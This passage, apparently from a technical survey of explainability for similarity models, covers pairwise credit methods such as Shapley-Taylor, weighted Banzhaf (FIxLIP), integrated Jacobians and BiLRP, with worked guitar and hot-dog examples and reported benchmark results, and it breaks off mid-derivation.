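If the examples are labelled, we can train a classifier to find the direction instead of subtracting one average from another. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on embeddings from encoders that had already learned to place pictures with the same label close together. They then used Grad-CAM to explain the classifier's score for each class. The "dog" score minus the "cat" score is, apart from a constant, the dot product of the embedding with $d$, where $d$ is now the "dog" weights minus the "cat" weights.

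On CIFAR-10 and a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the resulting maps tended to be more faithful and less sensitive to small changes in the picture than maps for conventionally trained classifiers, but they differed less from class to class. The map for "cat" may highlight much the same regions as the map for "dog", so the "dog" map is a poor explanation of why the model chose "dog" over "cat". Subtracting one map from the other before Grad-CAM drops the negative values would explain that choice more directly.

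A learned direction can ignore variation within a group that would distort an average. But no single direction can separate the foils from the corpus when the foils lie exactly between its two halves, as in the example where $d$ was zero. The user has to ask separately why the picture is like guitars alone rather than ordinary players, and why it is like prominent players rather than ordinary ones. For $x$, the person region gets −1 for the first question and +1 for the second.

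## Shapley and Banzhaf credit for pairs of parts

The methods of the last two sections credit the parts of one input at a time. They can show that $y$ came out ahead of $b$ because of the person in it, but not which parts of the query that person matched. To show that, we need to credit pairs made of one part from each input. Game theory can do this if we treat the parts of both inputs as players in the same game.

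### Harsanyi dividends

In the example from the first section, Ann alone earns 10, Ben alone earns 20 and the two together earn 50. The Shapley value splits their surplus of 20 equally, but we could also record it as something that belongs to the pair. The economist John Harsanyi did this for groups of every size in 1963. The Harsanyi dividend of a group $S$ is what the group earns beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

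$$d(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} d(T), \qquad d(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset).$$

Ann's dividend is 10, Ben's is 20 and the pair's is 50 − 10 − 20 = 20. If the two earned only 25 together, the pair's dividend would be −5, because their work would overlap. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with words, a film review in which the combination of "never" and "forget" adds a lot to a language model's estimate that the review is positive.

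Dividends lose no information, since the value of any group is the sum of the dividends of all the groups inside it. But a game with 20 players has over a million dividends, so an explanation has to condense them. The Shapley value does this by splitting each dividend equally among the members of its group, which leaves one number per player.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) introduced a rule that can stop at pairs. Each player keeps their own dividend, and the pairs share everything else:

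$$\phi(\{i\}) = d(\{i\}), \qquad \phi(\{i,j\}) = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{d(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}.$$

Each of the $\binom{|T|}{2}$ pairs in a group $T$ gets an equal share of the group's dividend, and all the credits together add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the rule gives the ordinary Shapley value if we stop at single players instead of pairs.

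Suppose a caption contains the words "hot" and "dog", and one patch of a picture shows a hot dog. The score rises by 12 if both words and the patch are present, and otherwise it doesn't rise. The only dividend is 12, for the group of three. That group contains three pairs, so each word gets 4 with the patch, and the two words get 4 with each other.

We can also compute the index without dividends. The quantity

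$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

measures how much more $i$ adds to the group $T$ when $j$ is there too. The Shapley-Taylor index of a pair is the average of this quantity over all orders in which the players can arrive, where $T$ contains everyone who arrives before both $i$ and $j$.

Hamilton and colleagues, who derived the dividend formula above, describe the resulting explanations as uniquely specified, which is true only with an extra axiom. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency no longer determine a single rule once pairs can receive credit. The Shapley-Taylor index needs a further axiom about how to distribute the dividends of larger groups, under which none of the 12 points for the hot dog can go to a single word. That choice is reasonable, but other rules can assign very different credits,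 as a table below shows.

### Matching the parts of two pictures

To apply this to similarity, Hamilton and colleagues make every part of $x$ and every part of $y$ a player, and mask both inputs at once:

$$v(S) = s\bigl(\mathrm{mask}_a(x,S),\, \mathrm{mask}_b(y,S)\bigr).$$

The reference $a$ replaces the missing parts of $x$, and $b$ replaces those of $y$. The value is $s(x,y)$ when all parts are present and $s(a,b)$ when all are missing. The credits of all parts and pairs therefore add up to the pair difference, $s(x,y) - s(a,b)$.

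For an encoder that averages its feature map, followed by a dot product, we can read the credits off directly. Write $x_p$ for the vector of channel values at location $p$ of the query, and likewise for the other pictures. The embedding of the masked query is $e_a$ plus $(x_p - a_p)/HW$ for every location $p$ in $S$, and the embedding of the masked result has the same form. Their dot product is

$$v(S) = e_a \cdot e_b + \sum_{p \in S} \frac{(x_p - a_p)\cdot e_b}{HW} + \sum_{q \in S} \frac{e_a \cdot (y_q - b_q)}{HW} + \sum_{p,q \in S} \frac{(x_p - a_p)\cdot(y_q - b_q)}{H^2W^2},$$

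where $p$ runs over locations in the query and $q$ over locations in the result. Each term appears exactly when the parts it mentions are in $S$, so these terms are the dividends. No group of three or more has a dividend, and neither does a pair from the same picture. The credit of a matching pair is therefore simply

$$\phi_{pq} = \frac{1}{H^2W^2}\sum_c (x_{c,p} - a_{c,p})(y_{c,q} - b_{c,q}).$$

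Summing this over all locations gives $(e_x - e_a)\cdot(e_y - e_b)$, the interaction from the section on choosing the reference. The credits for single parts of the query add up to $s(x,b) - s(a,b)$, and those for single parts of the result add up to $s(a,y) - s(a,b)$. That section split the pair difference into the same three pieces, but here each piece is divided further among parts or pairs.

In the guitar example, $b$ is the guitar alone and $a$ is either zero or the person alone. The pairs that match a guitar with a person always get 0, and the rest of the credit depends on the references:

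| References for $x$ and $y$ | Guitar with guitar | Person with person | Single parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and zero | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Zero and guitar alone | 0 | 1 | 4 (guitar in $x$) | 5 |
| Person alone and guitar alone | 0 | 0 | 4 (guitar in $x$), 1 (person in $y$) | 5 |

The second row explains why $y$ beats $b$. The credits for its pairs add up to the lead of 1, and the match between the two people gets all of it. The remaining 4 is the query's score with the foil, so an explanation of the lead should show the pairs and leave out the single parts.

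In the third row, the interaction is 0, so the pairs get no credit even though the total is 5. With these references, a program that displays only the lines between matching regions shows an empty picture.

The pair credits form a table with a row for each location in the query and a column for each location in the result. Each row is a heat map over $y$ for one region of $x$, which the two side-by-side heat maps couldn't provide. Hamilton and colleagues used such rows to transfer labels from one picture to another. When the references are zero, the formula is the same as the correlation layer that many vision networks use to match points between two images.

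The table also contains the single-part credits from the section on Shapley credit for the parts of one input. If $a$ is zero, adding up a column gives the credit for that region of $y$, and adding up a row gives the credit for that region of $x$. This helps when the foil is misaligned. With the foil's guitar in the second region, the credits are:

| | Guitar region of $y$ | Person region of $y$ | Sum |
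|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar region of $x$ | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Person region of $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | −3 | 1 |

The table's columns give misleading credits of 4 and −3, while its rows give sensible credits of 0 and 1. The −3 arises because the person region of $y$ gains 1 by matching the person in the query but loses 4 by replacing the foil's guitar.

The formula does not hold for cosine similarity. Suppose the guitar picture $b$ is the reference for both inputs, and $x$ and $y$ each differ from it only by an added person. Two guitar pictures have a cosine of 1. Adding a person to one of them lowers it to 0.89, and adding a person to both restores it to 1. Each person alone therefore gets −0.11, and the match between them gets +0.21. The dot product would give 0, 0 and 1. With more regions, cosine also produces dividends for larger groups and for pairs within one picture. Hamilton and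 colleagues estimate the credits either by regression or with Integrated Hessians, a gradient method that the next section covers.

### Estimating pair credits by regression

Kernel SHAP finds Shapley values by fitting a linear model to the scores of random mixtures. Hamilton and colleagues add a term for every pair:

$$v(S) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S}\phi_{ij},$$

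and give each subset the weight

$$\frac{|N|-1}{\binom{|N|}{|S|}\binom{|S|}{2}(|N|-|S|)}.$$

As in Kernel SHAP, the fit must match the scores of the empty set and the full set exactly. Here it must also match the scores of the single parts exactly. In practice, Hamilton and colleagues give all these sets a weight of 100 million. Matching these scores fixes the credit of each single part at its dividend and makes the total correct.

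The paper doesn't prove that the pair terms then equal the Shapley-Taylor indices, but they do, and the argument is fairly short. Every game is a weighted sum of simple games in which one group $T$ has a dividend of 1 and all other dividends are 0, so we only need to check those. If $T$ has one or two members, the model fits the game exactly. If it has $t \geq 3$ members, the Shapley-Taylor index gives $1/\binom{t}{2}$ to each pair inside $T$ and 0 to all others. The error of this solution on a subset $S$ is

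$$h(S) = \mathbf{1}[T \subseteq S] - \binom{|S \cap T|}{2}\Big/\binom{t}{2},$$

where the first term is 1 if $S$ contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. Since the total is fixed, the solution is optimal if the weighted sum of $h(S)$ over all incomplete subsets that contain a given pair is the same for every pair. With $n$ players, of whom $s$ are in $S$, the weight is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n-3}{s-2}} = (n-2)\int_0^1 p^{\,s-2}(1-p)^{\,n-1-s}\,dp,$$

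so we can compute the sum by keeping every other player with probability $p$ and integrating over $p$. Compare a pair with both members in $T$ to a pair with one. Apart from a common factor, both terms of $h$ contribute $1/(t-1)$ less for the second pair, so their difference stays the same. From one member in $T$ to none, both contribute $1/t$ less. The sum is therefore the same for every pair, as required.

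Two later papers on regression for interactions cover other indices. *Faith-Shap* keeps Kernel SHAP's original weights and adds the pair terms, which gives a different rule. It shows that this is the only rule that satisfies the four axioms and is also a best fit of this kind. Fumagalli and colleagues prove a regression formula for the pairs of the 1999 Shapley interaction index, and support the formula's extension to larger groups with experiments. The weights thus determine the rule, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) also observes for regressions without pair terms.

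Hamilton and colleagues report that their regression often needs about ten times fewer evaluations than the original sampling method, which estimates each pair separately. They claim "orders of magnitude" in the abstract, but the figure in the paper itself is ten times. They measured the reduction on randomly initialized networks with 15 inputs, which have only 105 pairs. Two pictures with 50 superpixels each have 4,950 pairs. For such pictures they used 20,000 samples, or about four for each number they had to estimate.

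A more serious problem is that the regression relies mostly on mixtures that contain few parts. With 60 parts, 45% of subsets sampled in proportion to these weights contain just two parts, and 73% contain five or fewer. The single-part credits depend entirely on inputs in which all other parts are missing. With blank references, Shapley-Taylor credits are therefore based mostly on how the encoder treats nearly empty pictures, which it has rarely or never seen in training.

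### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

FIxLIP, the method that Baniecki and colleagues proposed in 2025 for encoders such as CLIP, lets the user control how much of the input stays visible. The players are the patches of a picture and the tokens of its caption, and the value of a subset is the cosine similarity when only those patches and tokens remain. The method fits the same kind of model, with a constant, single terms $e_i$ and pair terms $e_{ij}$. Its weights correspond to keeping each part independently with probability $p$:

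$$\min_{e} \sum_{M \subseteq N} p^{|M|}(1-p)^{|N|-|M|}\bigl(v(M) - \hat v_e(M)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat v_e(M)$ is the score that the fitted model predicts. The resulting pair terms are weighted Banzhaf interactions. The Banzhaf value, an older alternative to the Shapley value, averages what a player adds over all subsets equally instead of over all orders of arrival, which corresponds to $p = 0.5$.

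With 60 parts and $p = 0.7$, a typical sample keeps about 42 parts and almost never fewer than half. A higher $p$ keeps the inputs closer to the encoder's training data, though a picture with 30% of its patches missing still isn't a normal photograph. A lower $p$ is more informative about what a few parts do by themselves.

In return, the user gives up efficiency. A weighted Banzhaf explanation is the best overall fit to the sampled scores and doesn't have to match the score of the complete input. The hot dog example shows how the rules differ:

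| Rule | Each pair | Each single part | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| *Faith-Shap* | 6 | −2 | 0 | 12 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $p = 0.3$ | 3.6 | −1.1 | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $p = 0.5$ | 6 | −3 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $p = 0.7$ | 8.4 | −5.9 | 4.1 | 11.7 |

The credit for a word paired with the patch rises with $p$ because the other word is more often present to complete the match. The negative credits for single parts correct for the pair terms, which would otherwise predict too high a score when only two of the three parts are present. They don't mean that "hot" lowers the score, so anyone who reads the single terms without the pairs can easily get the sign wrong.

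In the guitar example under the dot product, all five rules give 4 to the guitars and 1 to the people, because no group larger than a pair has a dividend.

A user who prefers heat maps can convert the pair credits back into credits for single parts with the formula $e_i + p\sum_j e_{ij}$. At $p = 0.5$, the guitar and the person get 2 and 0.5 in each picture, the same as when we halved the double-counted credits earlier. At $p = 0.7$, they get 2.8 and 0.7, which adds up to 7 over both pictures, although the score is 5. These heat maps can rank the parts, but their credits don't generally add up to the score.

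### From $m$ masks to $m^2$ scores

Keeping each part independently also reduces the number of encoder runs, because we can draw masks for the picture and the caption separately and then combine every masked picture with every masked caption. With 1,000 masks for each, the encoders process 1,000 pictures and 1,000 captions, and a million dot products between their embeddings give a million scores. If we drew new masks for both inputs each time, the same 2,000 encoder runs would give only 1,000 scores.

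This doesn't work directly with the Shapley weights, because they depend on the total number of visible parts in both inputs. Baniecki and colleagues say it isn't known whether one can separate those weights into independent distributions for the picture and the caption.

A million scores made this way contain less information than a million independent ones, because each masked picture is used in 1,000 of the scores. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of the fitting error is unbiased and that its variance, in this example, is between what 500 and a million independent scores would give. Where it falls in that range depends on the inputs. With SigLIP-2, a more recent encoder of the CLIP type, the method made running the model about 20 times faster and the whole process about five times faster. In the main experiments, this allowed about 2.1 million scores per explanation,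 compared with 131,000 for the version with Shapley interactions in roughly the same time.

When there are too many pairs to fit, Baniecki and colleagues first compute credits for single parts and keep only the 72 parts with the largest credits, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This can drop a part whose strong positive and negative pairs cancel out. For the test of matching words to pictures, they keep all the parts but fit only the pairs that link a word with a patch.

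### Results on COCO and ImageNet

Baniecki and colleagues tested FIxLIP on the 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO that CLIP scored as most similar to their captions. In insertion and deletion tests, FIxLIP found parts whose removal quickly lowered the score and others whose removal raised it. It did better than two methods mentioned earlier, Grad-ECLIP for single parts and XCLIP for pairs. Explanations with $p = 0.7$ were more accurate while at least half of the input remained, and those with $p = 0.3$ were more accurate once less than half remained. Results were worse for encoders that use more patches.

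FIxLIP has an advantage in these tests because it can choose a new set of parts to remove at each size, using its pair terms to predict which parts work well together. A method that credits single parts removes them one after another, so each set contains the previous one. FIxLIP's advantage is a benefit of knowing the pairs, but it means the curves compare ways of choosing subsets as well as credits.

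Another test measured how well the explanations ranked randomly masked inputs by their scores. The competing methods reached a rank correlation of only about 0.5. FIxLIP did better, which isn't very surprising because it is fitted to exactly such scores. A more informative result is that explanations fitted at $p = 0.7$ predicted the scores of inputs masked at $p = 0.3$ much better than the reverse. A high $p$ is probably a better starting point for a user who doesn't know which to choose.

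For the test with four joined pictures, described in the section on single-input methods, Baniecki and colleagues used photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the share of credit that linked words and pictures correctly:

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
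| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Both versions of FIxLIP did about equally well however many objects the caption named, while XCLIP did better than both when it named two or more. This test measures only the pairs that XCLIP credits, so the better method depends on whether the user wants to see the matches or to predict what happens when parts change.

They also used this test to compare encoders. The ranges below cover captions with one to four objects:

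| Size of encoder | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, large patches | 0.81–0.85 | | 0.89–0.90 |
| Base, small patches | 0.81–0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Large, small patches | | 0.81–0.85 | 0.80–0.85 |

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that pairs explain SigLIP-2 more faithfully than they explain CLIP. SigLIP-2's scores could also be higher because the model itself is better at connecting each word with the right object, and the test can't separate these two causes. The encoders also weren't tested on all the same combinations of objects. SigLIP and SigLIP-2 split the words "goldfish" and "ipod" into several tokens, so Baniecki and colleagues left out combinations with those words for these models, which left only three of the ten combinations of four objects.

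Single examples can still reveal things that a heat map would hide. In one, the strongest pair linked the word "doll" in the caption to an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". A heat map would have highlighted both, but a viewer might well have assumed that "doll" matched an actual doll.

### Phrases as players

If "hot dog" were one player in the hot dog example, the 12 points would be the dividend of a pair, the phrase and the patch, and all the rules would give the same result. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała et al., 2026) applies this idea to BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model for medical images. Its tokenizer splits "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot, into pieces such as "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". When these pieces are the players, random masks leave meaningless fragments in the caption, and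 the credit is spread over pieces that a doctor can't interpret.

ParseFIxLIP runs a grammar parser on the caption and groups words with their modifiers. Each group becomes a player, so "saddle" and "embolus" always appear or disappear together. Grouping also reduces the number of pairs.

Rymarski and colleagues tested the method on radiology images with captions. They measured the area between the insertion and deletion curves, which is larger for better explanations. On captions of fewer than ten words, the area was 0.79 with grouped phrases and 0.73 with raw tokens. This difference was much smaller than the variation between captions, which had standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.34, respectively. On captions of more than 30 words, raw tokens did slightly better.

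Rymarski and colleagues suggest that raw tokens may do better on long captions because they follow the model's scattered attention to adverbs and other noise. But if removing those words changes the score, the model does use them, and a faithful explanation should show that. For long captions, Rymarski and colleagues instead emphasize adjusted $R^2$, a measure of fit that penalizes explanations with many terms. Grouping tokens into phrases did much better on adjusted $R^2$, but the fit without the penalty was similar. So phrases make the explanation shorter and easier to read, but not clearly more accurate for long captions.

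Their examples suggest that BiomedCLIP sometimes relies more on marks added to an image than on its medical content. In one image, an arrow pointing to a nodule mattered more for the word "nodule" than the nodule itself. When they turned a liver scan upside down, its similarity to the caption fell from 0.46 to 0.31, and the credit moved from the anatomy to the numbers printed on the image. A link between the word "arrow" in a caption and an arrow in the image is less worrying, since the caption mentions it. These are single images, so they don't show how often the model relies on such marks. The groups also depend on the parser, which wrongly separated "breast" from "nodule" in one caption.

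### A foil instead of blanks

FIxLIP hides a patch by setting its pixels to zero after the usual normalization, which amounts to filling it with an average colour. It hides a token by making the encoder ignore it, but keeps the markers for the start and end of the text. Its reference is therefore a plain picture with an empty caption. Like other blank references, this is suited to explaining why a picture and a caption match at all. Hamilton and colleagues used blurred pictures to measure their pair credits, so those credits weren't relative to a competing result either.

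The definition of the game doesn't require blanks. For a text query with two competing pictures, one could fill each hidden patch of $y$ with the patch of $b$ at the same position, but the patches have to line up, and the mixtures combine two photographs. This is hardly possible for two competing captions, because their tokens have no natural order in which to replace each other. "A man playing a guitar" and "an old guitar on a chair" differ in length and grammar, and most mixtures of them aren't sentences.

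It is easier to leave the blanks as they are and explain the difference between two scores. The players are the parts of the query, of the result and of the foil:

$$v(S) = s\bigl(\mathrm{mask}(x,S),\,\mathrm{mask}(y,S)\bigr) - s\bigl(\mathrm{mask}(x,S),\,\mathrm{mask}(b,S)\bigr).$$

By the linearity and dummy axioms, which weighted Banzhaf interactions also satisfy, the credits are those for $x$ and $y$ minus those for $x$ and $b$. In the guitar example, they are:

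| Pair | Credit for the lead |
|---|---|
| Guitar in $x$ with guitar in $y$ | +4 |
| Guitar in $x$ with guitar in $b$ | −4 |
| Person in $x$ with person in $y$ | +1 |

The two guitars cancel wherever they are in the pictures, and nobody has to match the regions of $y$ with those of $b$. The same calculation works for captions of different lengths. It takes only 1.5 times as much computation as one explanation, because both scores can use the same masked queries. Baniecki and colleagues didn't test FIxLIP on differences between results, so it is unknown how well it would identify the reason for a small lead. A lead of a few hundredths could easily be smaller than the error of the two fits. The user couldn't reliably detect this from the sum of the weighted Banzhaf credits, because they needn't add up to the lead. The user would have to compare the predicted lead with the actual one for the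 complete inputs and for some masked ones.

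## Gradient and relevance methods for pairs of parts

The game-based methods need only the model's scores, but thousands or even millions of them. With access to the network, we can compute how the embedding depends on each part of the input and use that to compute credits for pairs. These methods don't mask anything, but they still measure change from a reference, which usually isn't the one the user has in mind.

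### Integrated Jacobians

In 2023, Möller and colleagues extended integrated gradients to two inputs by following two paths, one from $r_x$ to $x$ and one from $r_y$ to $y$. They start from the interaction defined in the section on choosing the reference and write it as a double integral:

$$s(x,y) - s(x,r_y) - s(r_x,y) + s(r_x,r_y) = \sum_{i,j}\int_{r_x}^{x}\!\int_{r_y}^{y} \frac{\partial^2 s(u,v)}{\partial u_i\,\partial v_j}\,dv_j\,du_i .$$

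The mixed derivative measures how much faster the score rises with feature $i$ of one input when feature $j$ of the other is larger. For a dot product of embeddings, it is

$$\frac{\partial^2 s(u,v)}{\partial u_i\,\partial v_j} = \sum_k \frac{\partial e_k(u)}{\partial u_i}\,\frac{\partial e_k(v)}{\partial v_j},$$

where $e_k$ is the $k$-th number in the embedding. The first factor depends only on $u$ and the second only on $v$, so the double integral splits into two single ones. (This step fails for a cross-encoder, a model that reads both inputs together.)

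The table of all derivatives $\partial e_k/\partial x_i$ is the encoder's Jacobian. Its average along the straight path from the reference to the input is the integrated Jacobian:

$$J^x_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial e_k\bigl(r_x + \alpha(x - r_x)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The credit for a pair of features then combines the integrated Jacobians of the two inputs:

$$A_{ij} = (x_i - r_{x,i})\,\Bigl(\sum_k J^x_{ki}\,J^y_{kj}\Bigr)\,(y_j - r_{y,j}).$$

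In the guitar example, the encoder averages two regions, so every derivative is either ½ or 0. With references of zero, the two guitars get 4 × (½ × ½) × 4 = 4 and the two people get 2 × (½ × ½) × 2 = 1, as before.

A text encoder represents each token by several hundred numbers, so two tokens have a very large number of feature pairs. Because the credits are additive, we can sum them for each pair of tokens to get a matrix with a row for each token of one text and a column for each token of the other. In one of Möller and colleagues' examples, the matrix links "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other.

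The integral has to be approximated by a sum over $N$ points on the path. The error is easy to measure because it is the difference between the sum of the credits and the total they should reach. This error depends a lot on which layer supplies the features. For the best model in the 2023 paper, 50 points left an error of about 0.005 at layer 9, while layer 7 needed 1,000 points to reach 0.002. For the earliest layers, 2,500 points weren't enough. An equally deep RoBERTa model came within about 0.01 of the correct total even at the input.

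Later layers therefore take less computation to explain, but their vectors contain more information from neighbouring words. Explanations at these layers can also fail to show what lowered the similarity. In one example, the credits at layers 7 and 11 showed the word "poorly" lowering the similarity of two sentences, but those at the output did not. Across 1,000 test examples, 38% of the credits at layer 11 were negative, whereas 95% of those at the output were positive.

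Showing only the strongest few links can be misleading. The top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because the other pairs often cancelled much of the top pairs' contribution. Möller and colleagues had to include 78% of all pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points.

### References that don't score zero

The credits add up to the similarity score only if the reference scores zero with every input, so Möller's team shifted the embeddings and retrained the model, as described earlier. The 1.7-point loss mentioned there was for a model already trained to be a good sentence encoder. When the team started from language models without that training, the loss was 1.2 points for MPNet but 8.4 for RoBERTa.

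Write $c$ for the padding embedding that they subtracted. A footnote in the 2023 paper expands the shifted dot product:

$$(e_x - c)\cdot(e_y - c) = e_x \cdot e_y - e_x \cdot c - c \cdot e_y + c \cdot c .$$

The right-hand side is the interaction under the original encoder. So for an unmodified model with a dot product, the credits already explain the interaction exactly, apart from the numerical error. The adjustment and retraining are needed only to turn the interaction into a useful similarity score.

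The sum of the credits can differ greatly from the score. Suppose the encoder in the guitar example adds a bias of (1, 0) to every embedding. The embeddings of $x$ and $y$ become (3, 1), and a blank picture has the embedding (1, 0). The score of $x$ and $y$ is now 10, but the credits add up to 10 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 5, so half of the score is unexplained.

*Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (2024), by the same three researchers, presents a model with exact attributions that performs as well as the original, and a way to compute approximate attributions for unadjusted models. A 2025 survey by Opitz and colleagues, including Möller, describes the correlation between approximate and exact attributions as sufficient but doesn't give a figure. Users can check the gap for their own inputs by embedding the two references and computing the three extra scores.

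The 2024 paper also used the attributions to study the models and found that the models mostly ignore negation, though the "not good" example is an exception. Opitz and colleagues cite independent evidence from a test in which search models ranked documents that differed only in a negation. Most of the models did about as well as random ranking, or worse.

### Images and captions

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024), by Lucas Moeller (the Möller of the earlier papers), Tilli and colleagues, applies the approximate version to CLIP, with a black image and a string of padding tokens as references. The method assigns a credit to every pair of image patch and caption token. A user can select a phrase to see a heat map of the image patches it matched, or select a region of the image to see which words matched it.

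They compared the method with four others that credit pairs, including one that multiplies the embeddings of patches and tokens. In one test, they deleted image patches in order of credit and measured the area under the score curve, where lower is better. On OpenAI's original CLIP, their method reached 16.3 and random deletion 20.5. The other four methods were between 20.3 and 24.0, so none of them did clearly better than random deletion. When they deleted words instead, InteractionLIME, which fits a simpler model to CLIP's scores, did about as well as their method.

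Another test used COCO photographs in which annotators had drawn boxes around the objects. For a word naming an object, the patch with the most credit was inside the right box 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the best alternative. This accuracy also depends on the model. For a CLIP-type model trained on LAION, it rose from 63% to 83% after further training on COCO, with the same attribution method.

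In the LAION model, the share of positive credit inside the box ranged from 92% for sheep to 7% for snowboards. Object size may explain some of this range, since even an evenly spread map puts more credit in a large box than in a small one. But about half of the worst failures involved scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. Moeller and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training may not teach it to tell such objects apart.

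In photographs with two different objects that the caption mentions, the credit between a word and its own object was positive in 97% of cases, and the credit between a word and the other object was negative in 66%. CLIP thus seems to penalize mismatches as well as reward matches, and a method that drops negative values would miss the penalties.

### The XPLAINSIM toolkit

In March 2026, Opitz, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Similar, but why?*, released a Python package called XPLAINSIM, which computes approximate integrated Jacobians for unmodified text encoders. (It also offers two other approaches, one that trains embeddings with interpretable sections and one that compares graphs of the sentences' meanings.) The raw token matrices tend to be rather flat and hard to read, so the package can reduce them to a list of links in two ways:

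- MaxAlign links two words if each gives the other its highest credit.
- FlowAlign turns credits into costs, so that a high credit means a low cost, and finds the cheapest way to move all the weight from the words of one sentence to those of the other. It links the words between which enough weight moves.

The toolkit's developers compared these links with human word alignments for English and ten other languages. FlowAlign scored up to 0.64 on F1, which combines the share of a method's links that are correct with the share of all correct links it finds. Linking words by position alone scored 0.25. MaxAlign's links were more often correct, but it found fewer of the correct ones.

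They also examined a search model trained on MS MARCO, a collection of web queries and passages. For each word of a passage, they added up its credits with all the query words. Almost 98% of the credits for stop words such as "the" were within 0.05 of zero, while those for other words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70. So the model has learned to give stop words almost no weight, although it does the same with many content words.

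To compare two results, the user should work with the raw matrices. A list of links has no negative credits, and its credits no longer sum to a meaningful total, so subtracting one list from another wouldn't explain why one result scores higher. The package doesn't yet have a method for such comparisons, although its developers plan to add counterfactual explanations and Shapley values.

The method also requires a lot of computation, because it needs a separate gradient for every embedding dimension at every point on both paths. With 768 dimensions and 50 points on each path, that is 76,800 gradients for one pair of texts. A graphics card can compute many of them at once, but the toolkit's developers consider the method infeasible for long documents without further changes.

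### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) was designed for models with a single input. It applies integrated gradients twice. The first pass gives each feature a credit, and the second divides that credit among all the features, including the feature itself. To use it for similarity, we can join $x$ and $y$ into one input.

Its credits add up to the pair difference, $s(x,y) - s(r_x,r_y)$, instead of the interaction. The two totals are equal if the references score zero, but the methods still divide the credit differently. In the guitar example, the match between the guitars contributes 4. The first pass assigns 2 to each guitar. The second splits each 2 into 1 for the guitar itself and 1 for its partner, so the pair gets 2 and each guitar gets 1. Integrated Jacobians assign the whole 4 to the pair.

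This happens because Integrated Hessians moves both inputs from the reference at the same time, while integrated Jacobians move them independently. Moving them independently seems better for a dot product, where neither guitar contributes anything by itself. It is also simpler to compute, because splitting the integral avoids second derivatives of the whole model. Integrated Hessians is more general, since it also works for cross-encoders and can credit pairs within the same input.

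### BiLRP

BiLRP, the 2020 method of Eberle and colleagues, doesn't follow a path. It builds on the Taylor expansion near zero described earlier. For encoders in which doubling the input doubles the embedding, the only terms left are

$$R_{ij} = x_i\,y_j\,\frac{\partial^2 s(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j},$$

and they add up to the score. Eberle and colleagues call this baseline Hessian × Product. It gives the same credits as integrated Jacobians with a reference of zero, because scaling the input of such an encoder doesn't change its derivatives, and the average along the path is therefore equal to the value at the end.

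But the derivatives of deep networks are noisy, which makes the credits noisy too. BiLRP reduces this noise with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for classifiers. LRP passes the score back through the network one layer at a time, with each neuron dividing its share among the neurons that feed into it.

BiLRP does this for pairs of neurons, one from each input. Let $a_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer. The pair $(j,j')$ receives

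$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} \frac{a_j a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{l,l'} a_l a_{l'}\,\rho(w_{lk})\,\rho(w_{l'k'})}\,R_{kk'}, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma\max(0,w).$$

The fraction is the pair's share of everything that flows into $k$ and $k'$. The parameter $\gamma$ strengthens positive weights. For example, suppose a neuron in one branch receives contributions of 3 and −1 and has a relevance of 2 to pass on. With $\gamma = 0$, it passes on 3 and −1. With $\gamma = 1$, the positive contribution counts double, so the shares are 6/5 and −1/5 and the neuron passes on 2.4 and −0.4. The total is still 2, but the negative credit is smaller.

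This rule comes from a separate Taylor expansion at each layer. The reference is a set of activations at which both $k$ and $k'$ are just about to switch off. With $\gamma = 0$, the reference activations are all zero, and BiLRP is the same as Hessian × Product. With a larger $\gamma$, the reference differs between pairs of neurons and needn't correspond to any picture. BiLRP therefore has no single reference input to show a user.

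Tracking every pair of neurons would take far too much computation, but the rule can be factored. The fraction is a product of one share for each input, and in the last layer the relevance is a sum of products, $\sum_m e_{x,m}\,e_{y,m}$. This form carries over from each layer to the one below:

$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{jm}\,R_{j'm},$$

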